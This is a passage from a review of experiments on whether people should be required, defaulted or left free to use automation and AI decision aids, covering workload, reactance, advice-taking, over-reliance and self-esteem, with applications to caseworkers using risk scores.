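People who control automation have the added burden of deciding when to use it. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, a study funded by NASA, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured this burden with students on an earlier version of the multi-task simulator. Half of the students could press the space bar to automate the tracking task for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the others was paired with one of these students and received automation at the same moments, but had no control over it. Because this yoked design gives both groups the same amount of automation, any difference between them comes from having control and not from how much help they received.

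The students who controlled when they got help reported a higher workload than their partners, whose help came at times somebody else chose (73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5). They also made larger errors on the fuel task (182.8 compared with 127.7), and their tracking was no better. The researchers' explanation is that students with control had the extra job of watching their own performance and deciding when they needed help.

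Most students rarely requested automation, typically having the tracking task automated about 7% of the time, although a few went as high as 40%. The students who pressed the space bar most often tracked worst and reported the highest workload. The researchers take this as further evidence of the burden of requesting automation, but struggling students also had more reason to press.

In a companion experiment, an index computed from electrical signals at the scalp switched the tracking task between manual and automatic. Students whose own signals controlled the switching reported a workload of 58.6, compared with 73.5 for the students who used the space bar. The two groups came from separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned between them. Within the brain-signal experiment, students performed no better and reported no reliably lower workload when the signals were their own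 than when they were a partner's. The lower workload relative to the space bar group therefore probably came from not having to decide when to switch, rather than from better-timed switches.

The Army pilots, by contrast, rated their workload about the same with and without a choice, probably partly because the software prompted them to consider a handoff, whereas the students had to work out the timing themselves. The students also had to press again every ten seconds to keep the automation on, a problem similar to that of Kirlik's autopilot, which took almost as long to set up as the job it was for. The pilots also had thousands of hours of practice at dividing their attention. Because the yoked design works with anyone, experiments on students can reasonably show that deciding when to use help can be a burden, but they are a poor guide to how heavy that burden is for trained staff.

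A newer experiment, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), found little difference between asking for AI help and getting it automatically. Some participants pressed a button for help with a problem-solving task, and others received it after a period of inactivity. Both groups made about as much progress as people with no help, although AI support made individual moves more precise. Participants in the automatic condition had set the length of the inactive period themselves, so neither group had really lost control, and the automatic group did not have to decide each time whether to ask for help.

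The space-bar result suggests that an optional risk score can create work that an agency's usage figures would not show. A caseworker has to decide on every call whether to open the score, which takes some effort even when they leave it closed. Showing the score by default or requiring everyone to open it would remove that decision but add the work of reading the score.

### Requiring use first and allowing choice later

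An employer might also require workers to use an aid as training, then make it optional. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried this with a task in which people gathered evidence about ships' movements with help from a machine-learning aid. Participants first had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily. Later they could decide how much evidence to collect and when to switch the aid on.

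Once participants had the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still performed better than on trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that a short period of required good practice can improve people's later decisions in settings where they want to keep their freedom to choose.

The result of the ship experiment is more encouraging than the result in the emergency room, where physicians almost stopped using the heart-disease formula once it became optional. The difference may be due to the work the formula required. It may also matter that the ship experiment's participants had chosen to take part in a study and had no professional standing to protect.

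Comparing aided with unaided trials shows that training combined with free choice worked better than having no aid, but not that the required phase helped. People who were free to choose from the start might have done equally well, and the experiment would need a group like that to test this. The training also combined two requirements, so participants may have improved because they learned to gather more evidence rather than because they learned to value the aid. An agency considering a compulsory trial period could test its effect by requiring some offices to use the score temporarily, keeping it optional in others, and comparing use and decisions after the requirement ended.

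### One permitted action

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) varied how many actions an AI let people choose from, whereas the previous experiments all varied when people got help. In this online experiment, 274 people supervised a delivery drone. They watched ten videos of about 40 seconds, each ending in an emergency such as strong wind, a failing propeller or an obstacle. After each video, they had seven seconds to pick an action, such as flying higher or landing at once. Depending on the group, the AI left six, four, two or one of the six actions available and greyed out the rest.

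People with only one permitted action could either click on it or let the time run out and lose the drone, which is a strict form of required compliance. They made more correct decisions than any other group and decided faster. They found the task less demanding than people with four or six options did. But they felt less autonomous than every other group, and they rated the work as less meaningful than people with two or six options did.

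The gain in accuracy followed from the experiment's design. In the nine scenarios that counted, the AI never greyed out the correct action, so anyone left with a single option was right if they clicked it. If the AI had removed the correct action in one scenario out of five, people with a single option could have saved at most 80% of the drones, however good their judgement. The result doesn't show whether people could catch an AI's mistakes, which is the usual reason for having a supervisor.

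The loss of autonomy does not depend on the design in the same way, and it appeared quickly. On a seven-point scale, the gap in felt autonomy between people with one option and people with six was 0.45 after the first scenario and 0.95 after the fifth, and stayed at about that level. The gap in how meaningful the work seemed grew more steadily, from 0.31 after the first scenario to 0.71 after the ninth. The AI was always right in those scenarios, so participants were not reacting to bad advice. This agrees with the prediction that requiring people to follow an AI makes them think less of the arrangement even when it works. Enjoyment of the task did not differ between the groups, though the median session lasted 40 minutes, which is short compared with a job.

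Giving people two options avoided most of the damage. People with two felt about as autonomous as people with six, and Faas and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding more. They suggest that an AI could therefore rule out bad actions without making people feel powerless. But an employer might also abuse this, they warn, by offering trivial choices so that staff feel in control. For example, a caseworker might have to accept the score's recommendation but be allowed to choose the wording of the letter.

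Among participants who had more than one option, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions, by about five percentage points for each extra point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues suggest that autonomy may help performance, but the effect could easily run the other way. Participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone in each scenario, and saving it may well have made them feel more in control.

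With nearly 70 people per group, the study could detect moderate differences, so its findings on autonomy are more secure than those from the Army experiments. The participants were members of the public recruited through a website, not drone pilots. Faas and colleagues expect experienced pilots to mind the restriction more, because they are used to flying the drone themselves, while professional supervisors might mind it less. Reactance theory also predicts this for the pilots, because they would be losing a freedom they used to have.

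Faas and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by De Vreede, Raghavan and De Vreede that is closer to the ordinary use of a decision aid. Some participants always had the AI's support available, while others chose each time whether to reveal it. Those with constant support felt less autonomous but made better decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that the better decisions had little to do with autonomy, because the support was mostly accurate and people who had to turn it on probably used it less.

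## Advice experiments: asked for, shown unasked, or required

Advice, unlike an autopilot, leaves the whole decision to the person who receives it. A rule about advice therefore mainly affects whether people see the advice and how they judge it. Researchers studied both effects with human advisers before studying them with software, and their results suggest how staff might react to a score they did not ask for.

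### Advice nobody asked for

People tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, as Gibbons, Sniezek and Dalal reported in 2003. Unrequested advice therefore often reaches people who have already decided, and for that reason alone it should have less influence than requested advice, even on those who don't mind getting it.

The adviser's apparent motives matter too. Landis, Fisher and Menges (2022), in *How employees react to unsolicited and solicited advice in the Workplace*, studied nearly 900 workers, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The workers tended to see unsolicited advice from colleagues as self-serving and requested advice as meant to help. They were just as suspicious when the adviser was a friend. Software has no career to advance, but caseworkers may suspect the managers who installed it of serving themselves.

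In *Imposing Advice on Powerful People* (2019), participants were less inclined to use imposed advice than advice they had permitted, and powerful people were less inclined to use imposed advice than others were. In *Advise with Permission?* (2017), people likewise rated permitted advice more highly than volunteered advice. If people react the same way to software, senior staff will resist a compulsory score more than junior staff will, and a caseworker may receive the score better if they are first asked on screen whether they want to see it.

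People can also want advice without asking for it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* examined wanting and asking separately, using a survey about recent conversations and a hypothetical scenario. People responded better to advice when they wanted some. They judged unsolicited advice less useful than requested advice and were less likely to act on it, but the difference depended on how receptive they were. Requiring staff to use a decision aid may therefore cause little resentment among those who would like help but haven't asked for it.

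Much of this evidence consists of ratings, intentions and memories of conversations, and people who dislike being given advice may still follow it. The evidence about the mechanism is better. In a web experiment on advice with 955 people, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025, *Pushing Reactance Theory*) found that the process described by reactance theory explained the responses better than the alternatives.

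### Free and paid advice

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, measured how far advice moved people's answers when they could decline it and when they could not. Participants guessed the dates of events in US history, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and earned 40 cents for every answer within ten years of the truth. They then answered the same 15 questions with a guess beside each one from another person, who knew no more than they did. This advice was free in one round and cost $4 in another, so a buyer needed ten more correct answers to break even.

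In the first experiment, 73 students could accept or decline the advice. In the second, 88 people received it automatically and paid for it in the paid round. In the last column below, people who declined the advice are counted as giving it no weight.

| Advice | Share who received it | Weight among those who received it | Average weight over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, could decline | 95% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
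| Free, automatic | 100% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Paid, could decline | 56% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Paid, automatic | 100% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Taking away the choice made almost no difference to the weight people gave free advice, because nearly everyone wanted it anyway. For paid advice, it lowered the weight among those who received the advice but raised the average across the whole group by half, as in the example of the agency that makes its score compulsory. But the two experiments used different participants, and Gino did not randomly assign people between them, so the differences between 0.46 and 0.42 and between 0.72 and 0.62 may not be due to choice at all.

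The effect of payment is easier to interpret, because the same people received both free and paid advice. In the first experiment, those who bought advice gave it a weight of 0.71 to 0.74, but gave free advice only 0.40 to 0.42. In the second, nobody chose to pay, yet paid advice still had more influence, so the difference cannot be explained by people valuing advice because they chose it. Gino attributes it to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to let money already spent affect later decisions. Staff seldom pay for a decision aid, but the effort of opening one might have a similar effect. If so, an aid that takes some trouble to consult would have fewer users, but each would give it more weight.

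Questions about data in some of Gino's other papers led to the Many Co-Authors project, which traces the origin of the data in all her papers. The project covers this paper in *Living #136*. Inclusion is not evidence of a fault, but other researchers need to replicate the results before anyone relies on the exact figures.

### Recommendations that backfire

People sometimes do the opposite of what an adviser recommends. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, showed 130 students the taste scores and calorie counts of four imaginary granola bars. Bar C had a higher taste score and fewer calories than bar B. The students then read a recommendation for or against one of the bars. When a health magazine recommended bar C, 71% chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine advised against it. These percentages are consistent with groups of only 17 and 14 people. A recommendation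 from a stranger at a shopping mall made no clear difference.

In a second experiment, with 90 students, some were led to expect that they might receive the bar they chose, and others that any bar they received would be picked at random.

| Share choosing bar C | Magazine recommended it | Magazine advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| Any bar would be random | 75% | 44% |

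The magazine's advice moved students toward its recommendation when nothing depended on the choice, and away from it when something did. Fitzsimons and Lehmann attribute this to reactance, because only the students with a real choice had a freedom to defend. The students who defied the magazine were the most confident that they had chosen correctly, but also the least satisfied with the experience. Fitzsimons and Lehmann accept that having a real choice may also have made students study the options more carefully, which could have contributed to the result.

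In the third experiment, 119 students also filled in a questionnaire on how strongly they react to rules and restrictions. Among the half who react more strongly, 53% chose bar C when the magazine recommended it and 79% when the magazine advised against it. Among the other half, the figures were 63% and 36%. Overall, 58% chose bar C in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the magazine had no effect.

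These three experiments had no group without a recommendation, so they do not show how many students would have chosen bar C unprompted. The magazine's recommendation also contradicted what students could see for themselves, unlike most advice. A risk score will occasionally contradict what a caseworker sees, for example when it is low for a family whose case notes are alarming. Reactance is most likely in such cases, and the score may also be wrong in them.

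### A chatbot that people had to message

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company known as BIT, compared optional and required use of a chatbot. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online experiment with adults in the UK and the US, who worked through short scenarios designed to produce well-known errors of judgement. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) BIT randomly assigned them to four groups:

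- no chatbot
- an optional chatbot, which they could open by clicking below the question
- a required chatbot, which they had to send at least one message before they could answer
- a required chatbot that asked questions to make them reflect and did not give answers

BIT writes in its summary that the third group "were shown AI advice by default", but its description of the method makes clear that they had to send a message first, so consultation was required. The group sizes also contain a mistake. They add up to 3,856, but BIT gives a total of 3,793, and the optional group supposedly grew from 1,072 to 1,081 after BIT removed its fastest 5%. The 1,081 should probably be 1,018, which would make the total correct.

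Each scenario had two versions, and the difference between the answers to them measured the bias:

- **Sunk cost.** Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered a better room free. They had already paid either $300 or $30 for the hotel, none of it refundable, which should not affect the choice.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver had taken the route on which 11% of drivers arrive late, instead of one on which 15% do. The passenger either caught or missed a flight, and participants chose the route for the next trip.
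- **Anchoring.** Participants estimated how many babies are born in the US each day, after a question that mentioned either 100 or 50,000. They knew that this number was random.
- **Decoy.** Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price, which can make the full package look like a bargain.

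The table gives the size of each bias. The figures for the optional and reflective groups, and for the decoy, come from BIT's regression table.

| Bias | No chatbot | Optional | Required | Required, questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (shift in the median answer) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
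| Decoy (fall in share choosing the cheap option, points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Required use of the chatbot substantially reduced the first three biases, while optional use clearly reduced only anchoring. But the optional group's results include people who never opened the chatbot, so it may have influenced those who opened it as much as it influenced the required group.

The required group's improvement came mostly from being told an answer. They also had to stop, type something and wait up to ten seconds for a reply, but that pause alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The reflective group had the same obligation and took just as long, yet their biases remained close to those of people with no chatbot. The effect of being told an answer is clearest for the births question, where the true figure is about 9,900 a day. Without the chatbot, the median answer after the low number was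 about 600. With required use, it was roughly 9,000 after either number, as one would expect if people were copying a looked-up fact.

Requiring people to consult an aid increases the effect of its mistakes as well as of its good advice. In the decoy experiment, required use tripled the bias, from 10 to 30 points. When the decoy was absent, the chatbot sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was there to distort people's judgement, which steered them to the cheap one. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could recognise the trick and then recommend the option that the trick promotes.

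A bias can shrink without choices improving, because two groups can also become alike by making the same mistake. In the meeting-room scenario, choices improved, and the share of people who kept the hotel fell from about 52% to 32% after a large payment and from 23% to 16% after a small one. For the taxi routes, the labels in BIT's regression table conflict with its text. Depending on which label is wrong, required use moved many people to the better route or to the worse one. A move to the better route is much more likely, since the chatbot only had to identify the lower of 11% and 15%.

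BIT then gave everyone a new sunk-cost scenario and a new decoy scenario without any AI, and found no significant differences between the groups. Required use of the chatbot had helped people with the question they were answering, but had not taught them to recognise the same error in a new one. It also had no clear effect on how people answered a moral question about sacrificing one person to save five, though the reflective chatbot made their answers to two versions of that question more consistent.

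### People who gave up

More people dropped out of the versions of BIT's experiment that demanded more of them. The completion rate was 94% with no chatbot, 83% with the optional one, 70% with the required one and 65% with the reflective one. The median time rose from about six minutes to almost ten. BIT found that people who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income than those who dropped out.

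This weakens the comparison, because the people who stayed in the required group may have been those most willing to take a chatbot's advice. About a quarter of the people who would have finished without a chatbot were missing from the required group. If all of them would have kept the hotel after the large payment, counting them would raise the hotel's share from 32% to about 50%, almost the same as the 52% without a chatbot. This assumption is extreme, but BIT's worst-case calculations also show that some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

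Dropping out is also a response to the requirement. The optional and required groups had the same chatbot and questions, but the share who left was 13 percentage points higher in the required group. Some may have resented having to use the chatbot, while others may have got tired of waiting for replies. Staff can't leave a job as easily as participants can leave an online experiment, so the same reluctance at work would probably lead people to consult the tool only as a formality. BIT's requirement would have allowed this, since typing "hello" was enough to meet it.

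### Recommendations sought or delivered automatically

*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people consult an aid only where it is likely to help, as a good user would. In most of the experiments, participants judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, with help from an algorithm they knew was 70% accurate. Working alone, most people were about 95% accurate on easy trials, so they did better without the algorithm. On hard trials they were about 52% accurate, little better than guessing.

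Liang and colleagues found that people tended to ignore an algorithm's advice on easy trials and rely on it on hard ones. If half the trials are easy, using the algorithm only on the hard ones gives the right answer about 83% of the time, compared with about 74% for never using it and 70% for always following it. In the first experiments the recommendation appeared automatically, and in the later ones participants had to request it and wait a second. People were selective in both cases, so showing advice by default doesn't necessarily make them follow it blindly, at least when they know how accurate both they and the aid are, which caseworkers seldom do.

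*Is it auto or manual?*, a conference paper by Liang, Donkin and Newell, describes two further experiments with moving dots. In one, participants could ask an algorithm for a recommendation. On easy trials, they asked more often when the algorithm was 80% accurate than when it was 70% accurate, although they hardly needed help. People with a free choice can therefore also consult a good aid too often.

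In the other experiment, the recommendation appeared automatically after 1.8 or 2.8 seconds. When it came sooner, participants were more likely to examine it and then disagree. Response times suggested that some people quickly accepted the recommendation as better than a guess, while others tried to combine it with what they could see. In an agency that displays its score by default, some staff may likewise adopt it at once while others weigh it against the file. The researchers tested requested and automatic recommendations in separate experiments, so the results do not show which leads to better decisions.

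### Leaving an aid closed on purpose

Some people may not open an aid because they don't want to know what it recommends. In *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?*, Momsen, Bachler and colleagues made the aid free and one click away, so effort could hardly explain why anyone ignored it. The participants, mostly students, chose which of ten customer orders to produce on a machine with limited capacity. The aid showed a combination that would earn them the maximum of €5.60.

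Participants who learned about the aid only after making a first choice opened it more often (85%, 185 of 218) than those who could open it before choosing (73%, 148 of 203). If people avoid aids to protect their self-esteem, the first group should have been more reluctant to look, because the aid might reveal that they had chosen badly. The result is evidence against the self-esteem explanation, at least where a mistake is private and nobody's profession is at stake.

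The participants who ignored the aid after making a first choice seem to have needed it most. They ended with an average of €2.07, compared with €3.09 for first choices across their group and €4.65 for those who opened the aid. Requiring everyone to look at the aid would probably have helped the people who ignored it, though some may have been too uninterested in the task to follow the advice.

In a second experiment, participants' choice of orders also determined how much another person earned. One aid showed participants how to earn the most for themselves, and another showed how to earn the most for the other person. Participants saw one aid and could reveal the other. When the hidden aid was for the other person's earnings, 51% opened it (76 of 150). When it was for their own, 63% did (75 of 119), so more than a third passed up free advice on how to earn more. Those who left this aid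 closed earned €2.31 and the other person earned €1.94, while those who opened it earned €4.19 and the other person earned €0.99.

Momsen and colleagues suggest that some people kept the self-serving aid closed to avoid being tempted. But people who had already decided to be generous would also have had no reason to open it, which would produce the same figures. A third group saw both aids from the start and left the other person €1.04 on average. Where the self-serving aid was hidden, the average across everyone was about €1.34. This difference may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that showing people an aid can make them pursue the goal it was designed for. A hospital that shows every doctor a cost-cutting recommendation may therefore influence doctors who would have preferred to think only about the patient.

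### Advice on demand and deciding first

Making advice available only on request can also reduce over-reliance, because people have to think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice first.

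When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the other three designs combined. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between those three, so the result doesn't show that giving people a choice about the advice helped more than making them wait for it. When advice was available on request, some people may also have relied on it less simply because they never clicked to see it.

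People identified the right ingredient about as often with the three slower designs (57%) as when they saw the suggestion at once (56%). With the slower designs, they did much better when the AI was wrong (27% correct compared with 8%), so they must have done slightly worse when it was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). The slower designs therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, which is worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice. Even with these designs, people did worse on the AI's mistakes than people with no AI, who were right 49% of the time.

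A newer experiment casts doubt on the benefit of making people decide before they see an AI's advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. An AI also made a prediction for each of 15 students and was wrong about four. Participants who had to answer first had roughly 60% higher odds of accepting the AI's mistakes. Answering first had no direct effect on how much they said they trusted the AI.

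Spillner and colleagues think that people who had already worked on a case were more open to a second opinion. The tasks may also explain the conflict with the earlier result, because thinking first helps people reject bad advice only if it helps them recognise it. People can notice that the AI has missed the rice by looking closely at a plate of food, but they can't tell from a table of grades that a student will drop out. The graduation task is more like the work of a child-protection hotline, so requiring caseworkers to record a judgement before they see the score may not reduce over-reliance, but it will let the agency measure how often the score changes their judgement.

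### Permission to adjust the advice

An organisation can also require people to start from an aid's answer but let them change it. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment allowed mattered relatively little. Similarly, in the drone experiment, people with two permitted actions felt about as autonomous as people with six.

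Letting staff make small adjustments to an aid's output could therefore make a requirement to follow it more acceptable while preserving most of the aid's influence. For example, a caseworker might have to use a risk score but be free to change it by up to five points. However, participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were choosing whether to use the algorithm, so the results show that people are more likely to choose an algorithm they can adjust. Staff who have no choice might see a five-point allowance as a token gesture, especially if they worry most about cases where they think the score is wrong by forty points.

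## Experiments that test workload, responsibility and self-esteem separately

An experiment that compares required with optional use, like BIT's chatbot trial, can't show whether a requirement works through workload, responsibility or self-esteem, because a requirement can change all three at once. Other researchers have studied these mechanisms one at a time. Only one of their experiments, on baggage screening, took away people's freedom to leave an aid switched off. The others varied the difficulty of the task, the instructions, who started the help, when the advice arrived, or whether anyone could see how much people relied on it. These experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strongly a requirement would trigger it.

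### Workload

If people use aids to save effort, they should use them more when the work is harder. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) tested this in three experiments. In the first, 150 undergraduates ran a simulated warehouse, where they had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up while also matching package barcodes. They could turn on an alert for full trucks that was right 86% of the time. The barcodes were either easy to tell apart or made of similar letters, such as OQPC and OQCU.

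With the similar barcodes, students matched fewer packages (81% compared with 93%) and dispatched fewer trucks on time (57% compared with 63%). But barcode difficulty did not reliably change how many turned on the alert (60% and 55%, p = .26). Their confidence in dispatching trucks unaided was about the same at both levels of difficulty (6.6 and 6.3 out of 10), so they may not have noticed how much worse they were doing. They also rated the harder version as only slightly more demanding (3.55 compared with 3.33 out of 5), so the experiment put little extra pressure on them.

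The second experiment used the task on which Patton and colleagues later tested a period of required practice. Fifty people recruited online had to work out which of 5, 10, 15 or 20 ships was following their own, and could turn on an aid that highlighted suspects. They turned it on in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% with twenty. This is weak evidence that difficulty increases use, because the difference was significant between five and twenty ships (p = .03) but not across all four levels (p = .13). However, the aid highlighted the right ship 89% of the time with five ships and only 62% with twenty. If participants noticed this drop in accuracy, it may have discouraged them from using the aid, and difficulty may have had more influence than the figures suggest.

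In the third experiment, Patton changed how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was, and found that perceived workload affected use. This fits the warehouse result, where a harder task that felt about as hard did not make people seek more help. Caseworkers might open an optional score more often on shifts that feel busy, but not on shifts when their judgement suffers without their noticing.

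*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) measured the wish to save effort directly. In this baggage-screening study, 253 students searched X-ray images for guns and knives for 20 minutes, and 129 of them could choose whether to use an automatic weapons detector. Before starting, they filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted the detector and wanted to reduce their mental effort. Trust predicted how often they used the detector (standardised coefficient 0.32), while the wish to save effort had little correlation with use (0.11, p = .24). With 129 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.28, so a modest link is still possible.

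Students may not have seen the detector as a way to save effort, because it took five seconds to check a bag and they had only ten seconds per image if they hoped to finish all 120. Use was generally low, and 18 students never turned it on.

These results suggest that a heavy workload alone gives people little reason to open an optional aid. But none of the experiments varied how much effort the aid took to use, so that part of the workload explanation remains largely untested. This effort seems to have discouraged Kirlik's pilots from using their autopilot, and a requirement to use an aid would add it to every case.

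### A detector that students could not switch off

Drzakowski began with an optional detector, but too few students used it or disagreed with it for the planned analysis, so it ran automatically on every bag for the other 124 students. Drzakowski calls this mandatory use, but the students could overrule the detector and did not have to read its result. This arrangement was at most a weak form of required consultation and close to default display.

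Students without a choice liked the detector more than students with a choice did (p = .01), the opposite of what we would expect if people resent losing control. After the task, the two groups trusted it about equally (p = .37). Drzakowski thinks the students without a choice liked it more because they had used it more. Liking and use were strongly correlated among students with a choice (0.61), but they may have used the detector because they liked it.

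The two groups followed different procedures and apparently were not randomly assigned, though they were similar in personality, confidence and initial trust. The students who could not switch off the detector had also never been able to do so in this task, so they could not resent losing that freedom. The result is therefore a better guide to how new recruits would react to a compulsory score than to how experienced caseworkers would.

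### Responsibility

Organisations often remind staff that they, not the software, are responsible for a decision. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment at the University of Graz, tested whether such a reminder makes people check an aid's advice. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one good applicant. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

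Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they were responsible for the selection and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
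|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors significantly increased checking on 4 of 18 measures, while the message about responsibility did not significantly increase it on any. Neither improved the selections, although people who had read the warning thought they had chosen better. There was little room for improvement, since every group made more than four correct choices out of five.

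The experiment does not rule out an effect of responsibility. For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on the number of detailed pages runs from about 4 fewer to 8 more, which includes an effect as large as that of the warning. It is also unclear whether the message made people feel more responsible. The researchers asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. Only one group had read about that law, so its higher agreement (3.50 compared with 2.64 out of 5) may just show that people remembered the instructions.

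*Check the box!* contrasts its result with flight-simulator research by Skitka and colleagues (2000), in which people responsible for their overall performance checked the automation more and made better decisions. One explanation it offers is that people perform better when they are responsible for how they make a decision, but not when they are responsible for its outcome. That doesn't fit the participants in Graz, who were responsible for how they decided because they expected to explain their reasoning. A better explanation may be that all three groups felt answerable, since people in experiments generally expect someone to evaluate them. An agency that adds "you remain responsible" to its score screen can't count on staff checking more. There is somewhat better evidence for telling staff that the score is sometimes wrong.

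Responsibility may also affect reliance when nobody has made clear what the person should do and what the aid should do. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, suggest this after an experiment in which 80 students sorted faulty products from good ones by the length of bars on a screen. The students worked alone first, then with an aid that showed a red or green cue. The measure of how well they told the products apart was sensitivity:

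*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Working alone, the students had an average sensitivity of 1.79. Half of them then got an aid with a sensitivity of 2.6, and half got one with 1.05. Students with the weak aid followed it to some extent, and their sensitivity fell to 1.6, even though they trusted it less than their own judgement (2.5 compared with 3.5 out of 5). On the common theory that people rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves, they should have ignored it. Students with the strong aid did not follow it enough and reached only 2.0, or 2.5 if they also learned after each decision whether they had been right.

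Wiczorek and Meyer propose that the students treated the aid as a teammate, and so felt they should take some of its advice even when the advice was poor, and contribute something themselves even when the aid was good. If so, a clear division of responsibility would reduce both errors. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and the experiment neither varied nor measured responsibility.

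The experiment does not rule out trust as an explanation either. Students who trusted their aid more accepted more of its all-clears (a correlation of 0.31), while students' confidence in their own judgement was not linked to how many they accepted. But the correlation combines students who used different aids. Those with the strong aid both trusted it more and followed it more, so the difference in quality between the aids could have produced the correlation by itself.

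The published averages are also weak evidence that sharing the task reduced effort. If the weak aid's mistakes were unrelated to which bars were hard to judge, following its cues as much as the students did should have raised their sensitivity to about 2.0, because even a poor second opinion contains some information. Their sensitivity instead fell to 1.6, which suggests that their own judgments of the bars got worse. They may have looked less carefully once a machine was also judging the bars, as Dzindolet and colleagues' account of shared effort predicts. They may also have been tired, since they judged 60 pictures alone and then 200 with the aid.

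No participant in these experiments was punished for departing from advice, so they don't show whether fear of blame makes people follow a score against their own judgement. That is probably the most important effect of responsibility when following advice is required.

### Self-esteem

Unrequested help can suggest that a person needs it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether this causes self-threat, the feeling that an event calls one's competence or independence into question. They asked full-time workers in the US to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In the first study (761 people), the helper was a colleague or ChatGPT, and the worker either asked for help or received a message that began "Hey, let me help you with this". In the second study (571 people), the helper was an AI built into the presentation software. It responded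 to a request, offered help and waited for an answer, or delivered a draft without asking. Participants then rated statements about threat, such as whether the helper made them question their competence, and about whether they would accept the help.

| Helper and type of help | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept help (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
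| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Built-in AI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Built-in AI, offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Built-in AI, delivered | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening in both studies, but the increase was three times as large when the help came from a colleague (1.00) as when it came from ChatGPT (0.33). Every average was below the middle of the scale, so participants mostly disagreed that the help threatened them. Unrequested help from software therefore seems to be a small threat to most people's self-esteem.

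Participants found being offered help no less threatening than being given it. This counts against the idea that caseworkers would mind a score less if it were first offered to them on screen. Participants felt least threatened when they imagined asking for help, although asking could seem like an admission of need. This doesn't show that proud people would ask, because the request was already part of the story.

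Participants rated imagined events. Harari and Amir also accept that the messages differed in more than who took the initiative. The AI that delivered a draft wrote that it "took the liberty" of helping and had used the worker's data, which might annoy people for reasons unrelated to self-esteem.

Harari and Amir also describe an experiment in which Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) found that proactive help from AI agents can lower people's self-esteem about their competence, particularly when the AI appears very knowledgeable. If this holds at work, improving an aid could make its unrequested advice harder to accept.

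Neither of these projects required anyone to use an AI. To find out whether a requirement that covers everyone is as threatening as an unrequested offer, researchers would need another version of the story in which company policy requires the whole team to use the assistant.

### What mediation analysis can prove

Harari and Amir conclude that unrequested help makes people less willing to accept it *because* it makes them feel threatened. They base this on mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. In its simplest form, the part that passes through is a product:

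indirect effect = *a* × *b*

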